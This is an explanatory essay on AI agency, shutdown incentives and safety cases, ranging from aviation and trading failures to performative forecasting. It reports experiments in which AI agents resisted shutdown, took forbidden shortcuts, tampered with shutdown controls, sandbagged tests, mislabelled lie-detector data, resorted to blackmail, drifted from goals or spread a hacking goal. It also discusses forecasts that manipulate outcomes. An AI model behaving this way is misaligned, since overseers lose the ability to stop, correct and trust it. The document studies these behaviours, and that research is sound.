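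The theorem assumes most of the five agent properties. The policy must be optimal, which trained policies rarely are. The agent must be far-sighted, because the shutdown result holds for long-run average reward, and at a discount rate of 0 the agent takes the best next state and ignores the options beyond it. Its goal must concern states of the world, which rules out artificial utility functions over whole histories, under which even a robot that only twitches counts as a perfect maximiser. It must also have an action that prevents shutdown. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that such agents would accumulate resources at others' expense.

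The argument is weakest in its use of "most", which refers to reassignments of rewards and not to the goals that training is likely to produce. Thorstad illustrates the problem by replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. By the same count, most reward functions would now favour entering Dreamland. If a sensible agent would treat all those states as much the same, then we learn little about shutdown by counting states either.

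A later theorem by Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár is meant to account for training. It assumes that an agent is equally likely to learn any reward function that fits its training. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) replies that this assumption ignores generalisation, because a model that has learned not to steal garden snakes is unlikely to steal an albino one. He adds that an agent with some regard for people's wishes would take an urgent request to stop as evidence that continuing is dangerous.

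These objections undermine the theorem as a forecast. They weaken the pharmacy argument less, because it starts from one known goal and doesn't rely on counting. *The Veto Variable* concedes that a direction without a magnitude "yields an incentive, not a prediction". Christian Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) similarly argues that power is a convergent goal, but that this often fails to predict what an agent will do. Tarsney thinks it predicts more when an agent has a chance of near-absolute power. Experiments are needed to measure how strong the incentive is in existing systems.

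### Agents that would not stop

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues ran the best-known shutdown test, which Thorstad describes in detail. They gave thirteen models a list of maths problems and announced partway through that requesting the next problem would trigger a shutdown. A model counted as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to allow shutdown reduced the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when the instruction put shutdown above everything else.

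Google DeepMind's interpretability team read Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning in the same test. Their paper, *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, attributes the resistance to a misguided attempt to finish what the model took to be its main task, and reports that the resistance vanished when the prompt made clear that shutdown came first. According to Thorstad, it also vanished when the team told models that they would be wiped and replaced by a more capable system, which should have increased resistance if the models had been protecting themselves. The test therefore shows that the models persisted too much with a given task, with no sign of a separate goal of survival.

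Larger tests since then have mostly found the same thing at lower rates. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) inserted stop requests into recorded software work. It ran 63,000 tests, covering seven models, 150 tasks or sessions, six kinds of request and ten insertion points in each recording. The agents could check a digital signature to see whether a request came from their operator. They failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on one set of programming tasks, 3.6% on a set of command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench 2) and 1.4% on real developers' sessions.

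The researchers also ran tests without the signature check. In other tests, they planted a false stop request in data the agent was reading, and the right response was to carry on. The table gives the results for the command-line tasks.

| Model | Did not stop, signature check available | Did not stop, no check | Wrongly stopped for a planted request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
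| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Much of what looks like resistance may therefore be doubt about who is asking, and a model that stops for anyone is hardly safer. But doubt does not explain every failure to stop. In 60.8% of the failures in the developers' sessions, the agent had already confirmed that the signature was genuine. The most common reason agents gave in those cases was that the task came first. In one test, Kimi K3 verified a request and then postponed the shutdown because its fix was "complete and unsubmitted".

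*Instrumental Choices* tested ten models on seven office-style tasks, each with an approved route and a shortcut, such as borrowing another team's budget or tampering with a shutdown control. Each model attempted every task three times under each of eight conditions, giving 1,680 runs. The models took the shortcut in 86 runs (5.1%), and two Gemini models accounted for 57 of those. The rate rose from 4 in 210 when the approved route was open and the shortcut forbidden to 37 in 210 when the researchers blocked the approved route. Telling the models that the task was critical made no difference.

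When the rules permitted the shortcut, agents took it 7.6 percentage points more often if it helped with the task than if it did not. In 74 of the 83 cases confirmed by transcript review, the agent had tried the approved route first. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found no evidence of coherent planning against users. These agents followed the cycle as far as replanning, then gave an obstacle too little weight because it was only a rule. In a small follow-up with the Gemini models, reminding the agents of the policy cut shortcuts from 13 in 18 runs to 4 in 18, and so did giving them an approved way to report being stuck.

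### When the agent's own future is at stake

*SurvAIval* comes closest to showing a goal beyond the task. It has 142 scenarios in which a simulated person gives an agent a decision about itself, such as whether to shut down or give up computing power. In one, a hospital pharmacy agent has to file a safety report about its own dose checks, and filing it will get the agent deactivated or restricted. Two language models judged the agents' behaviour, and fixed rules checked the record of tool use for the necessary step.

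Fifteen models showed self-preservation in 26.4% of 6,944 episodes, from 4% for Gemini 4 Argon to 64% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Self-preservation was defined broadly, as any behaviour that delays the agent's removal, whatever the reason. It includes handing the decision back to the person, which many people would call reasonable and which accounts for 43% of Claude Haiku 5.5's cases. In 70% of all self-preservation cases, the step toward removal never happened. Agents seldom refused outright; in 35% of the cases, the agent promised to take the step and never did.

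Agents gave their own fate as a reason in 37% of cases and the task in 30%. When Zhang and colleagues replaced permanent deletion with a restricted mode, cases in which agents cited their own fate fell from 10% to 3% of all episodes, while those in which they cited the task stayed at 12%. Stated reasons can be false, so the researchers also compared pairs of scenarios that differed in who or what would be harmed.

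| Decision | Rate when the agent bears the cost | Rate in the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Mislabelling deceptive transcripts used to train a lie detector | 21% if it will monitor the agent | 7% if it will monitor another agent or a person |
| Deliberately failing a knowledge test | 24% if a high score means replacement and deletion | 5% if the score has no such effect |
| Resisting an order to uninstall itself and delete its memory | 10% | 54% if the memory also holds a clinic's only copy of its notes |
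| Resisting a cost cut | 51% if it removes the agent | 64% if it removes an ordinary tool |

The results in the first two rows are hard to explain as over-persistence, because the task is the same and only the consequence for the agent has changed. They pass a version of the causal test for a goal that includes the agent's own continuation. The last two rows suggest concern for the work and the people who depend on it instead. Even the first two rows show a preference only within a single episode, not one that a model carries from task to task.

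All these scenarios are artificial. *The Law of Stop* notes that models often suspect they are being tested and that nobody knows how often such behaviour occurs in real use. In an earlier experiment by Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 found fictional emails about its coming shutdown and a supervisor's affair. Zhang and colleagues report that the model resorted to blackmail in 55.1% of the runs in which it described the situation as real, but in only 6.5% of those in which it called it a test.

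### Goals that drift and goals that spread

An agent can also fail by losing its goal. Arike and colleagues' *Technical Report* (2025) defines goal drift as a tendency to depart from a neutral baseline after meeting competing goals, or after pursuing another goal as a means to the original one. The researchers gave agents objectives that required mutually exclusive actions and followed them over more than 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that a model processes). Every agent drifted more when the task required adapting over a long period and other parties pressed for a different goal. This appeared to be partly because the agents increasingly repeated patterns from earlier in the text. A successor study, *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), again found that pressure from the context can undermine an agent's goal. In the hospital, an ordering agent might hoard in December because it hoarded during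 a shortage in March.

A goal can also persist across many agents. In July 2026, as Levine recounts, hundreds of AI agents took up the goal of hacking Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The goal came from another AI agent, not from a human. Investigators could follow the agents' plans because the agents had written out their reasoning. The agents did not need lasting goals of their own, since each could pursue one it had received in text.

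### Failures without a goal

A rival reading holds that most AI failures do not serve any stable goal. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a study from Anthropic and others, tested this by splitting a model's errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer lies from the right one, and variance is how widely its answers scatter around their own average. Incoherence is variance divided by total error. Suppose the right order is 65 boxes and a model orders 45 every time. Its squared error is 400, all of it from bias, so its incoherence is 0. A model that orders 45 half the time and 85 the other half also has a squared error of 400, but its average is right, so all of the error comes from variance and its incoherence is 1. A model that consistently pursues the wrong goal should have low incoherence, like the first one.

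The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general knowledge questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety, usually asking each question at least 30 times. In every setting, errors became more incoherent as the models reasoned longer or took more actions. Even on the same question, longer attempts were more incoherent than shorter ones, with similar accuracy, so the difficulty of the questions doesn't fully explain the pattern. Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent than smaller ones on easy questions, but no more coherent, and perhaps less so, on the hardest. When asked about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 gave a different answer almost every time.

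Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate a program that minimises a mathematical function step by step. As the networks grew, their bias fell faster than their variance, which suggests that they learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably. The researchers conclude that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks will more often resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

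The experiments do not fully support that conclusion. Incoherence is the share of error that comes from variance, so it can rise even while bias and variance both fall. The tasks had known right answers, and the researchers believe that training had not significantly rewarded their models for the wrong thing. Where training does reward the wrong thing, they expect the resulting bias to dominate as models improve. Incoherence is also measured from results, not attempts. A planner that tried every evening to falsify the stock records, and succeeded half the time, would show high variance although every attempt served the same goal.

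The agent tests don't fully support either reading. The same model often behaves well in one run and badly in the next, as the incoherence account predicts. But bad behaviour becomes more common when a shortcut is useful, or when a high test score leads to the agent's deletion, and noise alone would not explain that. The failures look like erratic behaviour biased by incentives.

Hägele and colleagues found that averaging several independent answers reduced variance in proportion to the number of answers and left bias unchanged. A hospital could therefore make an erratic ordering agent more reliable by averaging several of its draft orders each evening. But if the agent's score gave it a reason to hoard, averaging would leave that tendency in place and make the hoarding more consistent.

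## Decisions by fixed rules and reactive control

Many automatic systems work like the pharmacy's reorder rule, without comparing alternative courses of action. In reactive control, the current sensor readings, sometimes with a small amount of memory, directly determine the next action.

### Controllers, state machines and behaviour trees

A feedback controller repeatedly measures the error, which is the gap between a reading and a set value, and acts to reduce it. The most common kind, the PID controller, uses the formula

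output = P × error + I × (sum of past errors) + D × (rate at which the error is changing)

where P, I and D are constants that an engineer tunes. Suppose a simplified autopilot is 100 feet below its set altitude and P is 0.02 degrees of elevator per foot. The first term then raises the nose with 2 degrees of elevator. The second term grows if the aircraft stays too low, perhaps because it is heavily loaded. The third eases the correction as the aircraft nears its altitude, so that it doesn't overshoot.

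The formula doesn't predict what the elevator will do, even though the set value looks like a goal. If a mechanic connected the elevator backwards, the controller would make the error worse, like the thermostat connected to an air conditioner. By contrast, model predictive control, a more elaborate method common in chemical plants, is a planner with a short horizon. It simulates the results of possible sequences of adjustments and applies the first step of the best one.

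A finite-state machine has a fixed list of states and rules for moving between them, and its only memory is its current state. For example, the controller for a lift door can have the states open, closing and closed, and it switches from closing to open if something blocks the sensor.

A behaviour tree arranges many such rules by priority, and a program runs through the tree from the top many times a second. At some branching points it tries the branches in order until one succeeds, and at others it carries them out in order until one fails. A hospital delivery robot might have three branches: go to the charger if the battery is low, deliver a parcel if it is carrying one, and otherwise wait. If the battery runs low during a delivery, the robot goes to the charger without weighing the need to charge against the need to deliver the parcel.

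Purely reactive systems lack four of the five agent properties while they run. They do not choose by expected outcomes, plan ahead or maximise, and they have at most a set value instead of a persistent goal. Being reactive does not limit the fifth property, the range of actions, which depends on what people connect the system to. A few lines of code can switch on a lamp or sell shares. This applies to rules that people wrote and can read. A learned policy also maps inputs to actions, but it may plan internally.

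### A robot built in layers

In the early 1980s, researchers usually designed mobile robots to work in three stages. Sensors supplied a model of the surroundings, a planner used it to decide what to do, and another program carried out the plan. Gat (1998), in *On Three-Layer Architectures*, calls this the dominant view of the time. Its drawback was that every stage had to work before the robot could run.

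In *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot* (1986), Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, divided the work by behaviour instead. He built a bottom layer that could run the robot by itself, debugged it, and then added further layers without altering it. Each layer was made of small finite-state machines, called modules, that sent one another messages over fixed connections. They shared no memory, and no central program directed them.

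The bottom layer, level 0, kept the robot from hitting things. It used twelve sonar sensors to locate nearby objects. One module treated each object as if it repelled the robot with a force that weakened with the square of the distance, and added the forces together. If the total was large enough, a module called Runaway sent a command to move away. Another module halted the robot if something was straight ahead. With only this layer, the robot moved to an open space and stayed there until something approached. Two people could herd it through doors and between rows of disk drives.

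Level 1 made the robot wander. One module picked a new heading about every ten seconds, and another, Avoid, adjusted that heading using the repulsive force from level 0. Brooks gave Avoid's commands precedence over Runaway's by running a wire from Avoid to the input of the module that turned the robot. Any message on that wire replaced Runaway's command and blocked further commands from Runaway for a fixed period. Runaway kept working as before, so if the upper layer failed and Avoid stopped sending messages, Runaway's commands soon got through again and the robot could still move out of the way.

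Level 2 made the robot explore. When the robot had been idle for a few seconds, one module stopped the wandering and started looking for a corridor of free space. Another module, Pathplan, received the direction and distance of a point in that corridor. It sent headings to Avoid in place of the random ones until the robot's record of its own movements showed that it was close to the point.

The robot headed for the far end of the room, went around people who stepped in front of it, squeezed between obstacles and arrived. Sometimes a sonar error put the destination behind a wall. The attraction of the destination and the repulsion of the wall then nearly cancelled out, and the robot stopped. After a few seconds, the module that detected idleness started a new search, and the robot set off in another direction. No module had compared the two destinations or predicted the result of going to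 either, although to an observer the robot seemed to have given up and thought of a better idea.

However, the robot did have some goals. Levels 0 and 1 had none, but Pathplan stored a destination, which Brooks called a goal, until the robot reached it or the search restarted. Brooks later became stricter about goals. *Intelligence without Representation*, a history of his approach, quotes him as rejecting "explicit representations of goals within the machine" while allowing partial models of the world.

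The physical robot ran for a few hours in a laboratory and a machine room without a collision, though Brooks noted that the moving obstacles "have been careful to move slowly". He acknowledged that it could fail around a fast object or in a very cluttered room.

### What the pharmacy's rule guarantees

The pharmacy's rule is simple enough that a few lines can prove the wards never run short. If evening stock is 40 boxes or more, it covers the next day's demand, which never exceeds 40. If stock is lower, the rule orders enough to bring it back to 100 before the wards open, so no order ever exceeds 100 boxes. The proof covers every possible stock level, whereas nobody can yet prove anything comparable about what a language model agent will order.

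The proof assumes that daily demand stays at or below 40, deliveries arrive on time, and the stock figure is correct. The rule checks none of these assumptions. The table shows what the rule does in a normal week and in a week when demand triples. Both weeks start with 100 boxes in stock on Monday morning.

| Day | Normal demand | Evening stock | Order | Tripled demand | Evening stock | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
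| Monday | 15 | 85 | 0 | 45 | 55 | 0 |
| Tuesday | 14 | 71 | 0 | 42 | 13 | 87 |
| Wednesday | 18 | 53 | 0 | 54 | 46 | 0 |
| Thursday | 17 | 36 | 64 | 51 | 0 (5 short) | 100 |
| Friday | 15 | 85 | 0 | 45 | 55 | 0 |
| Saturday | 12 | 73 | 0 | 36 | 19 | 81 |
| Sunday | 13 | 60 | 0 | 39 | 61 | 0 |

The rule makes its mistake on Wednesday evening of the second week, when 46 boxes are left. The wards have used more than 40 boxes a day for three days, so a pharmacist who saw the stock would order more. The rule orders nothing because 46 is not below 40, and on Thursday the wards are 5 boxes short. An engineer could prevent this by raising the threshold to 60, but only after realising that demand might triple.

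The same figures could come from a fault. Suppose demand is normal but a scanner deducts three boxes from the records for every one that leaves the storeroom. On Tuesday evening the records show 13 boxes while the shelves hold 71. The rule triggers an order for 87, and on Wednesday morning the hospital has 158 boxes for a storeroom that holds 100. The order depends only on the recorded stock, so the response to an epidemic and a broken scanner is the same.

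### Why robots acquired planners

Brooks's approach worked well for moving around without collisions, but according to Gat, it soon seemed to reach a "capability ceiling". Herbert, one of the most ambitious robots of this type, was designed to collect drink cans from offices but proved unreliable. Longer tasks are difficult for a reactive system because the right action may depend on something its sensors cannot currently detect. For example, a robot fetching a can from another room may first have to move away from the can to reach the door. The designer also has to foresee how each new layer will interact with all the existing ones.

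A planner can work out such detours, but it may take so long that its model of the room is out of date before it finishes. Many later robots therefore had three layers. The bottom layer ran fast feedback loops, the middle one chose which loops to run and in what order, and the top one searched for plans without holding up the other two.

Driverless vehicles commonly divide the work similarly. One program chooses the route, another repeatedly plans the next few seconds of driving, and feedback controllers steer and brake. Many vehicles also have emergency braking that can override the planned movement. Humanoid robots have adopted a learned version of this arrangement. In Helix, which the robotics company Figure announced in 2025, a large model interprets the scene and instructions seven to nine times a second, while a smaller network adjusts the robot's movements 200 times a second.

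Adding a planner means the system again chooses actions by their expected outcomes, with whatever horizon and degree of maximisation the planner has. The reactive layers can still limit the harm from a bad plan, provided they can override the planner. An emergency brake, for example, offers much less protection if the planner can switch it off.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

An automatic function that makes the final decision is only as safe as its rule and inputs. Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed near Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019. Both aircraft were Boeing 737 MAXs, and all 346 people on board the two flights died. The *Final Committee Report*, by the Democratic staff of the US House Transportation Committee, blames design flaws, faulty assumptions about how pilots would respond, and management failures at Boeing and the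 Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator.

The flawed function was MCAS, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System. Boeing had added it because the MAX's larger engines changed how the aircraft handled when the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, was high. MCAS operated only when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up. If the measured angle exceeded a threshold, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, by up to 2.5 degrees to push the nose down. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but MCAS acted again if the measured angle was still too high five seconds later.

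The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one on each flight. On the Lion Air aircraft it used the left one, which mechanics had fitted the day before. That sensor read about 21 degrees too high, most likely because a repair shop had miscalibrated it. The aircraft was not close to a stall, and pushing the nose down did not bring the false reading below the threshold, so the condition for acting was met repeatedly. MCAS moved the stabiliser more than twenty times in the last six and a half minutes of the flight.

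For most of that time, the captain countered each movement with the switches. He then handed control to the first officer, whose corrections were too short to undo each movement fully, so the uncorrected portions added up. By the end, the first officer was pulling on the control column with about 100 pounds of force, and the aircraft was descending at more than 10,000 feet a minute.

Two switches between the pilots would have cut the power to the stabiliser motor. The pilots didn't use them, partly because neither the flight manual nor their training mentioned MCAS. The faulty sensor also set off warnings about airspeed and altitude, and a stall warning that shook the captain's control column for most of the flight. The first officer spent several minutes finding and reading the checklist for unreliable airspeed. The checklist that would have led them to the switches was for a stabiliser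 that moves continuously, but this one kept stopping and starting. On earlier 737s, pulling back on the column interrupted automatic nose-down movements. On this model, Boeing had disabled that safeguard whenever MCAS was active. An alert for disagreement between the two sensors did not work on this aircraft, because a software error had tied it to an optional display that Lion Air had not bought.

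Boeing had assumed that pilots would respond correctly within three seconds. Its simulator tests of the hazard covered stabiliser movements of 0.6 degrees, the limit in the original design, but not the later limit of 2.5 degrees. Its engineers and test pilots had discussed repeated activations and judged them no worse than a single one, because they assumed pilots would fully correct each movement. The evening before the crash, a different crew had the same fault on the same aircraft. They decided to use the cut-out switches after 3 minutes and 40 seconds and twelve activations, and then landed safely. Their written report did not mention using the switches, so the next crew had no warning.

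The FAA's review of the aircraft (2022) lists three safety issues with MCAS: its reliance on a single sensor, its repeated commands after each reset, and how far it could move the stabiliser. Boeing changed both the rule and its inputs. MCAS now switches off unless both sensors agree, and its total authority is limited, according to Leeham News' *FAA recertifies Boeing 737 MAX*. Flightradar24 reported that Ethiopian investigators gave the activation of MCAS as the probable cause of the second crash, though the American and French accident agencies, unusually, published separate comments.

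### Knight Capital

The trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because a rule in its software no longer had a working stopping condition. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the US securities regulator, describes the failure. Knight's order router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent these to the exchanges. An old function in the router, Power Peg, counted the shares already traded and stopped when the customer's order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003. In 2005 its programmers moved the counter to another part of the program but left the rest of Power Peg in place and did not retest it.

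In July 2012 Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme and reused the marker that had once activated Power Peg. A technician forgot to copy the new code to one of the router's eight servers, and nobody checked. When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers handled the marked orders correctly. On the eighth, the marker started Power Peg, which kept sending orders because it no longer had a counter to stop it. From 212 valid customer orders, the router produced 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want, and had sold another $3.15 billion of shares it did not own.

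Knight's staff had a chance to prevent the loss. From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent them 97 emails containing "Power Peg disabled", but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff did not act on them before trading began at 9:30. Senior staff noticed the unwanted shares soon after the opening, but the monitoring program had no automatic alarms, did not display the limits it was meant to help enforce, and fell behind when trading was heavy. The account where the shares accumulated had a $2 million limit, but nothing connected that limit to the router.

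Knight also had no procedure for disconnecting a faulty system from the market, so its technicians tried to repair the router while it was still trading. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly. The marker then activated Power Peg on those servers too, and the losses grew faster. Knight later paid $12 million to settle the regulator's charges. The SEC (2013) described the case as its first enforcement action under its market access rule.

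### Harm without a goal

Neither MCAS nor Knight's router did anything to stay in operation. The cut-out switches worked as soon as the earlier Lion Air crew used them, and the router could not find another way to the market. This is an advantage over an agent that replans around obstacles. But it helps only if people recognise the problem and know how to stop the system before the damage is done, and in both cases the design made that difficult.

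A rough formula for the damage is

harm = actions per minute × harm per action × minutes until someone stops the system

Knight's router made about 89,000 trades a minute for 45 minutes, at an average loss of about $115 per trade. One such loss would hardly have mattered to the firm, but repetition made the total disastrous. The formula understates the danger of MCAS, because pilots could correct a single movement of the stabiliser, but the uncorrected parts of successive movements added up to a disaster.

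Designers can therefore limit the harm by capping the total effect of a system's actions, and they can often verify such a cap in advance. Knight could have had its router stop automatically when unwanted shares passed $2 million. But it is hard to choose a limit that won't block the right action in unusual conditions. Suppose the hospital caps the rule's orders at 200 boxes a week, which limits the surplus a broken scanner can cause. In the week when demand really triples, the Tuesday and Thursday orders total 187 boxes, so the rule can order only 13 on Saturday, and on Sunday the wards are 7 boxes short. A higher limit would prevent that shortage but allow a larger surplus when the scanner fails. To do well in both weeks, the hospital needs some way to judge why the stock figure is falling.

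## Predictors whose forecasts guide decisions

A predictor can use evidence that the reorder rule does not, such as hospital admissions, reports of an epidemic, and the wards' usage records. If recorded stock falls fast while admissions stay normal, a broken scanner is a more likely cause than an epidemic, and the predicted risk of a shortage remains low. But the predictor's output is only a probability, so a person or a program still has to turn it into an order.

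### From a forecast to an order

Suppose that one evening the predictor gives the following chances of a shortage the next day.

| Boxes ordered | Chance of a shortage |
|---|---|
| 0 | 30% |
| 20 | 8% |
| 40 | 1.5% |
| 60 | 0.5% |

A fixed rule selects the smallest order that brings the risk below 2%, so the hospital orders 40 boxes. The rule also needs an instruction for evenings when no order does so, such as ordering 60 boxes and alerting a pharmacist.

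The preference for avoiding shortages comes from the rule. With a threshold of 10%, the same forecasts would lead to an order of 20 boxes, and with a threshold of 1%, to an order of 60. Another rule might minimise expected cost. If each box costs €5 in storage and waste, and the hospital counts a shortage as a loss of €5,000, then 40 boxes is the cheapest choice, with an expected cost of €275 (€200 for the boxes plus 1.5% of €5,000). If the hospital counts a shortage as a loss of €20,000, 60 boxes is cheapest. The forecasts are the same in every case, and they don't imply that running out is worse than having stock left over.

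Training can give the predictor itself a preference, though. Fornasiere and colleagues contrast a classifier trained on log likelihood, which they regard as having no goal, with one trained to give double weight to one class, which has a preference. Log likelihood scores a forecast by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. If a cautious designer counts every shortage twice, the best-scoring forecast for a true risk of p becomes 2p / (1 + p). The forecast rises from 1.5% to about 3% for 40 boxes and from 0.5% to about 1% for 60 boxes, so the hospital orders 60 under its rule. Anyone who reads the rule will think the hospital accepts a 2% risk, when it really accepts about 1%.

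The forecasts must also predict the effect of each order. In the hospital's records, large orders may often precede shortages, because pharmacists ordered more when they expected one. A predictor that learns only this correlation could predict a higher risk of shortage from ordering 60 boxes than from ordering 20, and the rule would then order too little.

A predictor fitted only to past records need not have any of the first four agent properties, and it can only output numbers. Together, the predictor and the rule still choose by expected outcomes in a limited way, because the rule compares orders by their predicted risk. They choose among four quantities, look one day ahead, stop at the first order that is good enough, and carry no goal from one evening to the next. If the supplier gives notice of late deliveries, the predicted risk rises and the order grows, so the system adapts as the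 planner did. Unlike the planner, it cannot find that falsifying the stock records would help, because the rule can select only from the four orders.

### Oracles and tools

The idea of making AI safer by restricting it to giving answers is older than current language models. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) analysed an Oracle AI, which acts in the world only by answering questions. They considered a superintelligent system whose goals might be flawed and concluded that even this narrow design presents considerable challenges. An oracle with its own goals can pursue them through its answers, for example by persuading people to give it more control.

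In the same year, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued that AI safety researchers had neglected a different possibility he called tool AI. He had raised it in a discussion the year before, according to *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. The forum post *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces his argument, addressed to an early AI safety organisation. His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes by distance and traffic and displays the best one. The driver can take that route, ignore it or change the settings.

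Karnofsky described tools and agents as two-step programs that first calculate which action would maximise some quantity, given a fixed set of data. An agent then carries out the action, whereas a tool displays it, along with its likely effects and the alternatives. If more data would help, a tool can recommend collecting it, and people decide whether to do so. Karnofsky thought of an oracle as an agent locked in a box, but he thought a tool had no motives that would require a box. He saw no reason to expect a tool to deceive its users, since neither of its steps is an instruction to bring anything about.

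Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the organisation Karnofsky was criticising, replied that the display step hides much of the difficulty. A chess computer's full reason for recommending a move is a tree of billions of positions, which no player can check. Designers would therefore want the system to produce explanations that people understand. To do that, it might have to model the user, predict the effect of each possible explanation, and select one on that basis. A pharmacy tool that selected the explanation most likely to prevent a shortage might exaggerate the risk. Yudkowsky also pointed out that much software acts without consulting anyone. A car, for instance, applies its stability control without asking the driver.

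Karnofsky's argument is strong when the display has a fixed format, like a route map or a table of four probabilities. It is much weaker when the system searches for the most effective thing to tell people, because the system then chooses its outputs by their consequences. The argument also depends on a person reading the output and deciding. The hospital has replaced that person with a rule, which makes the whole system an agent by Karnofsky's definition, though a very limited one.

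### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Even a table of probabilities can affect events if the people it concerns can see it. Suppose the hospital announces the risk of a drug shortage to its wards each evening. The wards ignore any figure below 30% but hoard the drug when the figure is higher. If the hospital announces 5%, nobody hoards and the risk is 5%. If it announces 80% that evening instead, the wards empty the storeroom and the risk becomes 80%.

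Both forecasts are accurate. Over many such evenings, shortages would follow the first announcement 5% of the time and the second 80% of the time. Statisticians call this kind of accuracy calibration. It gives the hospital no reason to prefer either announcement, although the patients would much prefer the first. An announcement of 50% would be wrong, because it would also make the wards hoard and raise the risk to 80%.

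Performative predictions influence the outcomes they predict, and a forecast that remains correct after its announcement is called a fixed point. Suppose an announced risk of 30% or more prompts staff to borrow boxes from another hospital, which cuts the risk to 5%, while a lower figure leaves the risk at 60%. There is then no fixed point, because any figure the staff hear will be wrong. The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible because publishing a forecast can make it wrong in this way. In 1954 Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, used fixed-point theorems to prove that accurate forecasts can exist even when people react to them, but they did not show how to find them efficiently.

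*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) gives a forecasting method that works however abruptly people react to the forecasts. It uses an algorithm that revises its forecasts after every outcome, and whose average error shrinks towards zero even if an opponent picks the outcomes. The forecaster runs the algorithm for n rounds, publishing each forecast and saving every version of the predictor, then picks one of the saved versions at random for each new case. The calibration error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n.

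In the borrowing example, the forecasts would settle around 30%. They would be slightly below 30% on about 45% of evenings, when the risk is 60%, and slightly above it on the rest, when the risk is 5%. Shortages would therefore occur on about 30% of evenings, as forecast, but staff would learn almost nothing from the forecasts about any particular evening. Perdomo proves that a predictor can even pass every calibration test in a very broad class, yet explain none of the variation in outcomes and have an expected error at least as large as that of any predictor in the comparison group.

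### When accuracy rewards steering

A common training score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where a shortage counts as 1 and no shortage as 0. This is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting its actual probability estimate, provided the report cannot influence the outcome. When the report can influence the outcome, the forecaster can also improve its score by making the outcome more predictable.

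In the hoarding example, the expected squared error is 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475 for the 5% announcement and 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 for the 80% announcement. The 5% announcement therefore scores better, and it is only by luck that it is also better for the hospital. If hoarding made a shortage 99% likely, an announcement of 99% would have an expected squared error of about 0.01 and would score better than the 5% announcement, even though it would lead people to empty the shelves.

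Scores can also reward false reports. Suppose the wards respond gradually, so that

actual risk = 10% + 0.8 × announced risk

The only accurate announcement is 50%, so an honest predictor has an expected squared error of 0.25, the worst of any possible announcement. Announcing 0% leaves the actual risk at 10%, and announcing 100% raises it to 90%. Both have an expected squared error of 0.10.

*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) shows that the forecast with the best expected score generally does not match the forecaster's beliefs. For questions with two possible outcomes, it gives scoring rules that bring the best-scoring forecast as close to a fixed point as desired, if there is a limit to how strongly forecasts influence events. It also proves that no such rules exist for questions with more than two outcomes.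 *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) adds audits to the two-outcome case, such as a subpoena for the documents behind a bank's published figures. It finds a simple class of rules that removes the incentive to manipulate, though a neural network would be harder to audit.

*From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), applies this worry to oracles in general. It argues that an oracle in a persistent world is an agent whose actions consist of text, though it has less control than other agents. Even an oracle whose only goal is to minimise future prediction error has an incentive to control events and to manipulate users into asking questions with more predictable answers.

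Whether a predictor has that goal is important, but accurate forecasts alone are not evidence that it does. The incentive depends on how a forecast can change the score used in training, as the table shows for the hospital's predictor.

| Training method | What a forecast can change in the score | Incentive to steer |
|---|---|---|
| Fit old records | Nothing | None |
| Publish various forecasts and reinforce those with the best score the next day | The next day's outcome | Towards predictable days |
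| Do the same, but with the total score for the year | Outcomes and later questions | Towards predictable days and easy questions |
| Refit every month to whatever followed the published forecasts | Nothing within one refit, but it affects later records | None from fitting, though errors can become self-fulfilling |

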